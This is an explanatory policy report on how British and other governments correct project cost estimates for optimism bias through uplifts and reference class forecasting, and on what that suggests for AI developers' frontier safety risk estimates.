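# Requiring bias-corrected risk estimates in frontier AI safety frameworks: lessons from government project appraisal

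## What is a bias-corrected estimate, and why require one?

A bias-corrected estimate is a forecast adjusted for the typical error of similar past forecasts. If finished railways have typically cost 40% more than their planners predicted, a planner who estimates that a new line will cost £100 million reports £140 million instead. Governments use such corrections in project appraisal, the assessment of costs, benefits and risks that officials make before committing public money. Since 2003, the British Treasury has told officials to correct their estimates of cost, duration and benefit in this way. The instruction remains in the current edition of its appraisal manual, the *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow for any proposal involving significant public spending. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting* (2025), a review of 61 studies, that Britain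 was the first European country to require corrections based on past outcomes for government transport projects, and that Denmark soon followed.

The corrections exist because the people who write an estimate may want it to be low. A city that wants a tram line estimates what the tram will cost, and a national ministry relies on that estimate when it decides whether to pay. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a stronger temptation to underestimate. The developer judges how likely its own model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and in most cases it also decides whether to release the model, whereas the city has to persuade the ministry. No government appears to require AI developers to correct their risk estimates for past error, so any account of how such a rule would work is an inference from other fields.

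The tram case is what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the example of a local government that asks the state government to fund a tunnel. Hardly anyone involved gains from an accurate estimate if it is high. The local government has the best information about the tunnel's cost, but it is competing with other applicants for the money. Its leaders will also face the voters long before the tunnel opens, since large infrastructure commonly takes 10 to 15 years from first plans to operation. Its consultants would like another contract, and the builders bidding for the work know they can often renegotiate the price later.

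### The planning fallacy and the outside view

People underestimate even when they have no conflict of interest. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also make the error when they are penalized for underestimating.

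Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is based on which evidence people use. Singular information is about the case in hand, such as the design of a building or the skill of its contractor, while distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. A planner who thinks through the steps of the job and the obstacles to each one is taking what they called the internal approach, now better known as the inside view. This approach goes wrong partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one. A planner who takes the outside view instead asks how long such buildings usually take. The answer already includes the delays that nobody foresaw, as Flyvbjerg (2021) points out in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in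 Project Management*.

In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum specialist how comparable teams had fared. He answered that about 40% had given up and that he could not recall any of the others finishing in under seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own guess, which was within the 18 to 30 months. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

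Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster predicts the outcome of a case from the recorded outcomes of similar finished cases instead of from the details of the case itself. In 2004, the British transport ministry adopted corrections that came from his work.

### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

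Optimism bias is the systematic tendency for estimates to be more favourable than results. Psychologists usually use the term for an honest error of judgement, while Treasury officials use it for the measured gap between forecasts and results, whatever the cause. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately giving a favourable estimate to win approval or money.

An honest estimate can still be biased. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students had nothing obvious to gain from a flattering answer. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own date. The averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation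 of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Errors like these are good candidates for correction because the estimates put the cases in roughly the right order and mostly miss in one direction.

The Sydney Opera House is an example of deliberate underestimation. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted construction under way before an election that his party might lose. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, he publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, low enough to win approval, and told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was about an eighth of the real one. On his account, the real overrun was nearer 100%, and most of the reported 1,400% arose because the published budget was set low for political reasons.

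Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about which cause matters more in a 2003 exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*. Flyvbjerg reports that they later agreed that both operate, and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. A comparison of railways and roads gives this some support. Rail promoters typically compete for discretionary grants, while road money tends to come in blocks that individual schemes don't compete for. In a study of 234 rail and road projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, deliberate slanting was a main stated cause of wrong traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The comparison isn't clean, though, because road projects are also more common, which gives road planners more chances to learn from their mistakes.

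Other researchers doubt that bias of either kind explains most overruns. They blame complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting, and they note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled". The dispute matters less for making a correction, because an official can correct a gap that keeps recurring in the same direction without knowing anyone's motives. Motives do matter once the rule is in force, because strategic estimators have reason to look for a way round a correction that honest ones have reason to welcome.

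### Why advice to be realistic is not enough

Telling estimators to be more realistic works poorly. In the research that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time, instead of 2% of the time. Warning people about this and urging them to widen their ranges did little to correct the problem, partly because the advice doesn't specify how far to widen them. Similarly, planners who add their own allowance for slippage start from the plan and adjust it too little.

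Buehler and colleagues also asked the same students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the students actually took, though a gap of that size could be chance in so small a group. Fewer than half the students finished by their worst-case date. The typical error, whether early or late, was still about 23 days. The students had moved their estimates in the right direction on average, but they didn't know whose estimates needed to move or by how much.

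Advice is even less effective when estimators underestimate on purpose. A senior consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why the engineers' cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

A mandatory correction, unlike the advice, supplies a number that comes from past errors and that the estimator did not choose. In 2004 the promoter of a second tram line in Edinburgh put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, which made about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and replaced the promoter's allowance with the transport ministry's percentages for rail, which came from the record of finished projects. A funder who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 57%, which made £400 million.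 Even a budget with a 50% chance of holding came to £357 million. According to Flyvbjerg's account, Arup found that the promoter seemed to have prepared the estimate rigorously, with a cost database and comparisons with other British schemes.

The Treasury also shifted the burden of proof to officials who believe their project is different. Under its general guidance, *Optimism Bias*, officials start from the higher of two published percentages for their type of project. They may use a lower figure only if they have clear evidence that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns, and somebody independent should verify that evidence.

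### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Most of the policies follow a similar sequence. The developer names the threats it is concerned about, most commonly that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, mount serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. For each threat it sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give significant help with a weapon to someone who has only an undergraduate science degree. It then tests its models and, when one approaches a threshold, adds safeguards such as security against theft of the model and filters or access limits that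 keep users away from the dangerous capability. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for holding a model back. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk, and somebody must judge whether it is low enough to proceed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company makes that judgement itself, in periodic risk reports that assess the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it.

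That last judgement corresponds to the promoter's cost estimate. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its reports, and it writes in the same policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### The missing outcomes

The British correction for roads is based on the forecast and final costs of 172 completed projects. The catastrophes that AI frameworks address have not occurred, so nobody can calculate the average error in estimates of their probability. This difference weakens the analogy between the two fields more than any other.

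The absence of a catastrophe also does little to confirm a low estimate. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000 a year. If that is right, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is right rather than ten times too low. By contrast, when a road runs 30% over budget, we can measure its planner's error from that one project.

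Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some predictions are essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Experts making these predictions have little besides the inside view and are usually overconfident. By contrast, weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the truth about as often as the forecasters expected, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also consider incentives, and expect the largest errors where feedback is poor and the estimator gains from a favourable number. By that reasoning, AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk should be among those with the largest errors, though this prediction rests on the developers' circumstances and isn't evidence that any particular estimate is too low.

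A developer might reply that its situation has no precedent. Project managers make this claim so often that Flyvbjerg calls the tendency "uniqueness bias". He notes that NASA's leaders rejected the claim even for the Moon landings, because the basic knowledge and technology already existed. But he grants that the outside view is impossible for a truly unique project, and that historical data may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes. A catastrophe caused by AI would be an unprecedented outcome.

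Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution, which is to compare percentage overruns instead of costs. The cost of developing one technology is little help in forecasting the cost of an unrelated one, but the percentages by which the two projects overran may be comparable, because they reflect how realistically people plan. Similarly, AI developers could score the smaller predictions that go into a risk estimate, such as how capable the next model will be or how long a safeguard will withstand attack. They could check those predictions within months. It is much less certain that errors in such predictions indicate anything about errors in the estimate of catastrophe, and how much of the method can be applied to AI depends on whether they do. The first place to test the method is project appraisal, where officials have had two decades to apply the corrections and to evade them.

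## How is a bias correction calculated?

British officials have used two methods since the early 2000s. Both start from past cost overruns, measured as percentages of the original estimates. Under the Treasury's general method, an appraiser looks up the average overrun for a type of project and reduces it for each risk that the project team has under control. Under the transport ministry's method, the appraiser uses the distribution of past overruns to pick a correction that would have covered the overrun in a chosen share of past projects, such as 80%.

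### The Treasury method

The Treasury's percentages come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, set out to compare plans with results for 80 large public projects from the previous 20 years, and found enough information on 50 of them. The consultants converted all costs to the prices of a common year, grouped the projects and averaged the overruns. They first tried grouping by sector, but typical prisons overran about as much as typical hospitals, so they grouped by kind of construction and difficulty instead. HM Treasury adopted these ranges for capital projects:

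| Type of project | Capital cost: upper | Capital cost: lower | Construction time: upper | Construction time: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, including IT | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |

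The upper figure for capital cost is the average past overrun rather than the maximum, except that Mott MacDonald lowered the equipment figure from 214% to 200%. The firm called it an upper bound because it believed estimates had improved, so that the worst recent projects were overrunning by about as much as the average project used to. The lower figure is a target for well-managed projects when the government awards the contract. Mott MacDonald set it by allowing for improvements seen during the study period and for newer procurement methods.

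Some of the averages are sensitive to individual projects. One project greatly raised the equipment figure, and another, which ran into a major environmental problem, strongly influenced the figure for standard civil engineering. The consultants also found disorganised archives and no reviews of finished projects.

An appraiser starts with the upper figure and reduces it using a list of causes. For each type of project, the Treasury publishes the share of the average overrun that each cause accounts for. The appraiser gives each cause a mitigation factor between 0 (not managed at all) and 1 (fully managed). If U is the upper figure, c the share for a cause and m its mitigation factor, then

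corrected uplift = U × (1 − (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …)).

A specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million, for example, counts as a non-standard building, so the uplift starts at 51% and the corrected estimate at £151 million. The largest cause on the list is an inadequate business case, such as one that doesn't clearly define what the hospital has to provide. It accounts for 23% of the average overrun. If the appraiser says that this cause is half managed, the uplift falls by 11.5% of its value, from 51% to about 45%, and the estimate to £145 million. If the appraiser says that every cause on the list is half managed, the uplift halves to 25.5% and the estimate falls to £125.5 million.

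In the Treasury's version of this example, the appraiser claims to have managed four causes fully and 40% of the business-case problem, which reduces the uplift to 39%. The measures cost £0.89 million and take £12 million off the estimate. One measure, considering only contractors who have built this kind of project before, costs the hospital nothing, and the appraiser treats it as fully managing the risk of a poor contractor.

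The shares are the weak point because they come from interviews in which people divided a past overrun among its causes. Mott MacDonald acknowledged that this took a large degree of judgement. The shares don't come from comparing hospitals that hired experienced contractors with hospitals that didn't, so the formula uses an opinion about what went wrong in the past as a measurement of how much a precaution will save. The mitigation factors are also judgements, so they can make the estimate too optimistic again.

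The lower figure is also hard to reach honestly. Mott MacDonald calculated that a specialist hospital needs to manage 92% of its expected overrun to reduce the uplift from 51% to 4%. But the causes listed as external, such as the economy, new legislation and changes in technology, account for about 27% of that overrun. An appraiser who had fully managed every other cause would still need an uplift of about 14%. To go lower, the appraiser would have to claim some control over events such as a stock-market crash, which the Treasury gives as an example of an economic cause.

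If the remaining uplift is still high by the full business case, the Treasury says that approval should normally be withheld or made conditional on more work. There are no standard percentages for benefits because Mott MacDonald had too little data, so officials work out how far benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile.

### The transport method

The transport ministry wanted its own figures, so it hired Flyvbjerg, who worked with the consultancy COWI. Their report, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), replaces the single average with a distribution of outcomes. They collected 252 finished projects from Europe and North America and compared each one's final cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build. Metros, conventional railways and high-speed lines had no statistically detectable difference in overruns,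 so the report groups them into one reference class of 46 projects. Roads form another class, and bridges and tunnels a third.

The next step is to put the overruns in order from smallest to largest. Half of the rail projects overran by 40% or less, and 80% of them overran by 57% or less. These two percentages are the uplifts for P50 and P80, the budgets that should hold with 50% and 80% probability. For a railway with an initial estimate of £300 million, the calculation is:

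- P50: £300 million × 1.40 = £420 million
- P80: £300 million × 1.57 = £471 million

The published guidance gives £504 million for the P80 budget, but this appears to be a mistake, because that figure comes from applying the 68% uplift for P90.

The funder chooses the percentile based on how much risk it can bear. Flyvbjerg recommended P50 only for funders that can tolerate a high risk of overrun, or that have many projects and can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another. A funder with a single project and no further money should use P80 or P90. The choice matters most for bridges and tunnels, where the uplift is 23% at P50, 55% at P80 and 83% at P90. He also warned that a generous budget can weaken cost control, because project managers tend to spend the money available.

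The two methods differ most in how they treat a claim that a project is better managed than earlier ones. Mott MacDonald thought that estimates were improving and built reductions into its formula. Flyvbjerg found that overruns on transport projects had stayed about the same for 70 years. He advised the ministry to lower the uplifts only when audits of finished projects showed that overruns were falling. He allowed exceptions for individual projects whose estimates already included the results of a thorough risk analysis, and suggested checking that their planned cost per mile was higher than on similar earlier projects.

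The transport figures also have weaknesses. Only three of the 46 railways were British, and the P90 figure depends on the four or five worst cases. Flyvbjerg also thought the uplifts were probably too low, since managers of projects that went badly have reason to withhold their data. He didn't adjust for this because the method was meant to remove guesswork, and any adjustment would have been a guess.

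### What more data changed

Sixteen years later the ministry commissioned an update from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) covers 355 rail projects, up from 46, and 977 roads, up from 172. It adds reference classes for delays and for benefits. Half of the 132 railways with passenger data carried at least 30% fewer passengers than forecast.

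It also gives separate uplifts for three stages of planning. British officials write a strategic outline case first, then an outline case, and finally the full business case on which ministers decide whether to build. The rail uplifts for capital cost are:

| Estimate to be corrected | P50 | Mean | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build, 2004 figures | 40% | not given | 57% |
| Full business case, 2020 figures | 19% | 30% | 60% |
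| Outline case, 2020 figures | 19% | 33% | 77% |
| Strategic outline case, 2020 figures | 19% | 56% | 121% |

The larger sample halved the P50 uplift and barely changed the P80. For the £300 million railway, the P50 budget falls from £420 million to £357 million, while the P80 budget rises from £471 million to £480 million. The consultants had also removed contingency, the money set aside for known uncertainty, from the original estimates. Removing it makes measured overruns larger, so it can't explain why the median fell.

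The consultants did not expect the median overrun to be the same at all three stages. They suggested that planners become attached to their first number and adjust it only slightly, and that large changes of scope affect a minority of projects, which would explain why only the worst outcomes improve as planning advances. However, the published P80 uplift is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline case than at the full case for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings and trains, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline case for all of them. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultants probably estimated one adjustment for each stage and added it to every class. If so, the constant median is a single finding that the seven classes don't independently confirm.

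The ministry asked four academics to review the work. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) called the analysis rigorous on the whole but doubted the constant median, because their own data on British rail improvements suggested a difference between early stages. They could not repeat the calculations because the project data were confidential.

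The reviewers' main criticism was that the consultants relied too much on the median. Suppose a ministry funds ten railways with initial estimates of £300 million each. With the P50 (median) uplift of 19%, it sets aside £3.57 billion. But a few very large overruns raise the average overrun to 30%, so the ministry should expect to spend £3.9 billion. It would be about £330 million short even though half of its projects stayed within budget. Even 30% may be too low, because the consultants left out the top and bottom 5% of outcomes when they calculated the mean. The reviewers objected that extreme overruns are part of the risk.

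They also asked the analysts to test the uplifts by calculating them from some of the projects and checking how well they predicted the others. Without such a test, the uplifts describe past projects accurately but haven't been shown to predict new ones. The 2020 curves are now in a workbook in *TAG*, the Department for Transport's appraisal guidance, where promoters can use them for additional analysis of uncertainty.

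### Which estimate is the baseline?

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate the analyst compares with the final cost. Suppose planners first estimate that a bypass will cost £100 million, ministers approve it at £130 million, a contractor signs for £150 million and the final bill is £165 million. The overrun can correctly be reported as 65% measured against the first estimate, 27% against the approved figure or 10% against the contract price.

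Part of the difference between the two British methods comes from the choice of baseline. Mott MacDonald measured most projects from early outlines, while Flyvbjerg used the decision to build, so the Treasury's averages tend to be higher. The baseline also makes one of Mott MacDonald's most striking comparisons harder to interpret. Conventionally funded projects overran their capital estimates by 47% on average, and privately financed ones by 1%. The consultants attributed much of the difference to private contractors taking on more of the risk. But they had measured the privately financed projects from the full business case, when planners know much more, and had counted only the extra capital payments made by the public client.

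Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and preferred the contract price. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that judging whether politicians were well informed when they approved a project requires the estimate they saw at the time. That reply is convincing for a rule about approvals. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that the real decision often comes well before the formal one, and that overruns measured from that earlier point are typically much larger.

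Whatever the baseline, officials have to apply the uplift to an estimate from the same project stage as the estimates used to calculate it. An uplift calculated from full business cases is too small for a first sketch and too large once construction is under way. Flyvbjerg suggested shrinking the uplift in line with spending during construction, so that a project that has spent 40% of its budget keeps 60% of its uplift.

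### How broad should the reference class be?

A narrow class contains projects that resemble the new one, but there may be few of them. Oxford Global Projects had cost data on six British bridges and tunnels, and their P80 uplift was 107%. For all 117 bridges and tunnels in its worldwide data, the uplift was 62%. A British bridge estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £207 million or £162 million, depending on the class. The consultants recommended the worldwide figure because they consider fewer than 20 projects too small a sample and found no statistically significant difference between the British cases and the rest. But with six cases, a test could easily miss a real difference, and De Reyck and colleagues asked the consultants to report large gaps even when they weren't significant.

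A broad class can mislead in other ways. The consultants left out 5,294 projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, because most were maintenance and improvement jobs with a median size of £650,000. Uplifts based on new railways would not suit such jobs. Classification also gives appraisers some discretion. The Treasury's table classes a general hospital as a standard building, with an uplift of 24%, and a specialist hospital as a non-standard building, with an uplift of 51%.

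In the *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel examining the ministry's methods wrote that estimates of optimism bias are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". The panel wants corrections to reflect details such as geology, complexity and the permissions a project needs. This criticism is reasonable, because a uniform uplift doesn't change the ranking of projects within a class. If two railways are competing for the same money, adding 57% to both estimates doesn't show which is less reliable.

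But the outside view works by ignoring most of those details. To tailor an uplift to geology, analysts would need enough finished projects to measure how much difference geology makes. Without them, planners would have to judge the effect themselves, which would return them to the inside view. The panel acknowledges that the evidence needs development. It also heard of cases in which planners based their costs on extremely outdated information, which better records could fix without any theory of bias.

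### Does the estimate already allow for risk?

Many estimates contain an allowance for things going wrong. In a quantified risk assessment, planners list the risks, give each one a probability and a cost, and combine them into a distribution for the total. The ministry's guidance on costs, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, includes an example with a base cost of £280,000, a P50 value of £312,000, a mean of £320,000 and a P80 value of £348,000. The chance of staying within the base cost is only 12%.

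An uplift from past overruns can be added to the base cost or to the mean that already allows for risk, but its size has to match. Oxford Global Projects calculated uplifts for base costs. The uplifts in force when De Reyck and colleagues wrote were meant for risk-adjusted means where these existed, and were much smaller. For a railway at the full business case they were 4%, compared with 30% in the update. If we borrow the ministry's example and read it in millions, the four possible combinations are:

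| Starting figure | With the 4% uplift | With the 30% uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Base cost, £280 million | £291 million | £364 million |
| Risk-adjusted mean, £320 million | £333 million | £416 million |

The planner has used the uplifts as intended only if the estimate is £333 million or £364 million. An estimate of £291 million leaves out most of the risk, and one of £416 million counts some of it twice. Flyvbjerg could not find out how much contingency the budgets in his 2004 sample contained. He told planners to add the uplift to a budget that already includes the standard contingency, which makes sense only if past planners allowed about as much contingency as planners do now.

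The ministry now keeps the two kinds of allowance apart. It requires optimism bias uplifts only in the economic case, where officials ask whether a scheme would still be worth building if it overran as much as past ones did. The contingency in the budget comes from the risk assessment, so a scheme can receive a budget based on a different cost from the one at which it passed the economic test.

### Is the gap really bias?

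The uplifts treat the average overrun as something to correct. The project management researchers Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto argue that error and complexity explain much of it, so planners can underestimate costs without being deluded or dishonest. Bad ground can double a tunnel's cost, which is much more than good ground could save. A planner who enters the most likely price for every item will therefore usually get a total that is too low. Costs also rise for good reason when clients change their minds during construction, for example by adding two stations to a line.

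Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that ordinary errors should fall on both sides of the estimate. In their original study, 86% of large transport projects overran, and an earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 95%. Bad ground and extra stations recur so often that an experienced planner should expect them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call it bias when planners leave them out every time. They also cite planners who admitted to underestimating deliberately.

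The 2020 data suggest that no single explanation fits every kind of project. About eight in ten road projects overran, which looks like consistent underestimation. Among 5,303 IT projects, only about four in ten overran. The median overrun was zero, so the typical IT estimate was accurate, but a minority of projects with very large overruns raised the mean to 42%. An uplift of 42% would be wrong for nearly every individual IT project, though it might be right for a government funding hundreds of them.

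The cause of past overruns matters most when it is a change in scope. If past projects grew because clients added to them, an uplift based on their costs provides money for additions that nobody has yet proposed. De Reyck and colleagues recommended sending projects with major changes back for fresh approval where possible. Uplifts would then not have to cover such changes, and could be smaller and more reliable.

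### Selection can look like bias

The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau raised a different objection in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). They showed that overruns can appear even when estimators are unbiased, because governments tend to choose projects whose estimates look favourable.

Suppose ten towns each propose a tram line, and every line would cost £100 million. The estimators are honest but imprecise. Five estimates are £80 million and five are £120 million, so the average is correct. The ministry approves and builds only the five lines estimated to cost less than £100 million. Each ends up costing £100 million, and an auditor later finds that every one overran its estimate by 25%. The five estimates that were too high never enter the record, because nobody built those lines.

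An official who wants to know what the approved trams will cost should still add 25% to their estimates. But if officials add 25% to every proposal before choosing, they make some estimates less accurate. The estimates of £80 million become £100 million, which is correct, but those of £120 million become £150 million, which is even further from the truth. An uplift calculated from approved projects therefore suits projects that have been approved or are likely to be, but it can mislead officials who use it to compare all the candidates.

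Selection could in principle produce overruns as large as the observed ones. If the honest errors in the example were 29% in either direction instead of 20%, the auditor would find overruns of about 40%, the median for railways in the 2004 data. The example is extreme, since real ministries also consider benefits and politics, and sometimes approve projects that look expensive. But selection still weakens the comparison between railways and roads that Flyvbjerg uses as evidence of deliberate distortion. If rail schemes compete harder for money, the approved schemes will include more underestimates, even if everyone is honest.

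Selection cannot explain direct evidence of intent, such as the several cases Mott MacDonald found in which "costs had been aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". Nor can it explain why students missed their own thesis deadlines, since nobody had picked them for their optimistic forecasts. Selection and biased forecasting probably both operate, but a record that contains only finished projects can't show how much each contributes.

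The same arithmetic would apply to an AI developer that released models only when their estimated risk fell below a fixed limit. Even if the company's estimates were right on average, the models it released would tend to be riskier than estimated, because some would have passed only because their risk was underestimated. The estimates for released models might therefore need correcting even if the company's estimators were shown to be honest. This effect is inferred from the logic of selection, and nobody has measured it in AI.

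## Did officials apply the corrections, and how did they get round them?

Both British methods leave officials room for judgement, so whether they keep the correction depends on who sets it, who checks it and what happens to people who ignore it. Britain, Denmark, Norway and NASA (the American space agency) handle this differently.

### Four designs

In Britain the department that wants the project also calculates the correction. The current *Green Book* (February 2026) requires an explicit adjustment at the outset of every appraisal. Officials should first look at how inaccurate past estimates by their own organisation or similar public bodies were. If they have no such evidence, they can use Mott MacDonald's percentages. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still uses the firm's 66% as the starting adjustment for a difficult engineering project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's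 *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) points out that this figure comes from only 13 projects.

The 2026 edition also states that departments should typically not give contingency money to a project's managers. Contingency is whatever remains of the uplift plus the value of any risks the team has not prevented, and departments use it to judge how much they might need in reserve.

Denmark's New Construction Budgeting rule covers roads, railways and public buildings. The Ministry of Transport administers it and holds part of the correction in a reserve above the project level, so project managers need permission to spend it. Norway's Ministry of Finance runs a single scheme for most sectors, including defence and IT. Outside consultants examine a project's cost estimate and prepare their own before parliament votes on the money. Parliament usually grants a budget close to P85, but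 the agency that builds the project has to aim for P50. If the consultants put P50 at 1.0 billion kroner and P85 at 1.2 billion, the agency aims to spend 1.0 billion and needs permission to use the other 200 million.

NASA normally requires a large project to have a budget and schedule that give it a 70% chance of meeting both. This is stricter than requiring a 70% chance of meeting each. If cost and schedule were independent, the project would need about an 84% chance on each. Late projects tend to be expensive, so the actual requirement for each is somewhere between 70% and 84%. The chance is estimated from a model of the project's own tasks and risks. It is an inside view that outsiders review, not a correction based on the record of finished projects.

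| Rule | Who sets the number | Who checks it | What happens if officials depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, *Green Book* uplifts | The sponsoring department | An independent reviewer, before any reduction | The approving body can withhold or qualify approval |
| Denmark, New Construction Budgeting | The Ministry of Transport | The same ministry, with outside reviewers | Managers need the ministry's consent to use the reserve |
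| Norway, external quality assurance | Outside consultants recommend it and parliament decides | The Ministry of Finance oversees the scheme | The project does not normally reach parliament without a review |
| NASA, 70% joint confidence | The project team, using its own model | An independent review board | Senior managers can accept a lower figure if they record why |

Norway's arrangement looks the hardest to get round, because the people who check the estimate answer to a ministry that is not promoting the project. In Denmark, the transport ministry both promotes railways and administers the correction. Norway's review applies only above certain thresholds, which Svejvig (2025) gives as 1 billion kroner for infrastructure and 300 million for IT. A sponsor could in principle avoid it by splitting a project into parts below the threshold, but this is a prediction from the design of the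 rule. Denmark has no defined lower limit for construction, though in practice smaller projects fall outside the rule.

None of the four rules appears to penalise an estimator whose forecast turns out badly wrong. A contributor to Administrativ Debat (2026), a Danish magazine, says that some countries have begun to sue people who produce misleading forecasts. Australia was among the first, and the contributor says the lawsuits have made forecasters more disciplined. This is plausible, but one person's impression is weak evidence.

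### How often do officials comply?

There appears to be no compliance rate that would allow a comparison of the four rules. HM Treasury acknowledged in its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) that the British government published very few business cases. Without them, nobody outside government could count how many projects applied an uplift, or how far appraisers reduced it. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), departments now publish the business cases for major projects consistently for the first time, so researchers could start to make these counts.

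Local politicians had long complained that the *Green Book* favours London and the south-east of England. In its 2025 review, the Treasury found no conclusive evidence that the *Green Book*'s method does so. It did not examine whether appraisers correct their estimates for optimism, so the finding gives no reassurance that they do.

Local officials told the Treasury that they typically had neither the staff nor the expertise to follow all of its guidance. The *Green Book* was then 148 pages long, its two guides to business cases had more than 100 pages each, and there were thousands of pages of supplementary guidance. In a 2018 survey, only 18% of local authorities reported having a dedicated team for data and analysis, and in a 2021 survey about 80% used outside help for transport modelling and economic appraisal. Some people therefore probably left estimates uncorrected because they were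 short of time or unaware of the rule, not because they were trying to evade it. The 2026 edition of the *Green Book* is more than 40% shorter.

Officials also complained about funders who reject any project whose benefits are less than, say, twice its costs. Such thresholds turn the ratio into a target. Suppose a bypass has benefits of £230 million and an estimated cost of £100 million, a ratio of 2.3. An uplift of 30% raises the cost to £130 million and cuts the ratio to 1.8, so the project loses its funding. An official who finds a reason to halve the uplift can keep the ratio at 2.0 and save the project. The Treasury has since told departments not to judge value for money by such thresholds, though it admits that the new approach is not yet routine.

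Some officials have complied when given an independent forecast. In 2018 Edinburgh's council was planning to extend its tram line. The project team had added 26% for risk to a base cost of £164.1 million, making £207.3 million. Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier compared this with 89 finished light-rail extensions and calculated that the allowance left a 39% chance of an overrun. The council wanted a 20% chance, which required £257.6 million, or 57% more than the base cost. It planned how to find the extra money if necessary, partly by accepting that the project would repay the council's reserves by 2037 instead of 2027. This account comes from *Improving Megaproject Performance through Better Decision Making*, in which the University of Oxford describes the benefits of its own researchers' work, so it is likely to feature successes.

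The council had a particular reason to be careful, because its first tram line had gone badly over budget. By the time the public inquiry into that line reported in 2023, the Treasury had been asking for 20 years for risk assessments to take account of optimism bias. The inquiry's chairman, Lord Hardie, recommended that the business case for any future light-rail project include such an assessment, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (2023).

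### The Danish Signalling Programme

The best-known failure of a corrected budget comes from Denmark. On 29 January 2009 parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to Rail Net Denmark, which manages the country's railway infrastructure, to replace every signalling system on the network. Rail Net Denmark had set the budget by reference class forecasting, then a new technique. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows the programme from when the estimate was made to when it collapsed.

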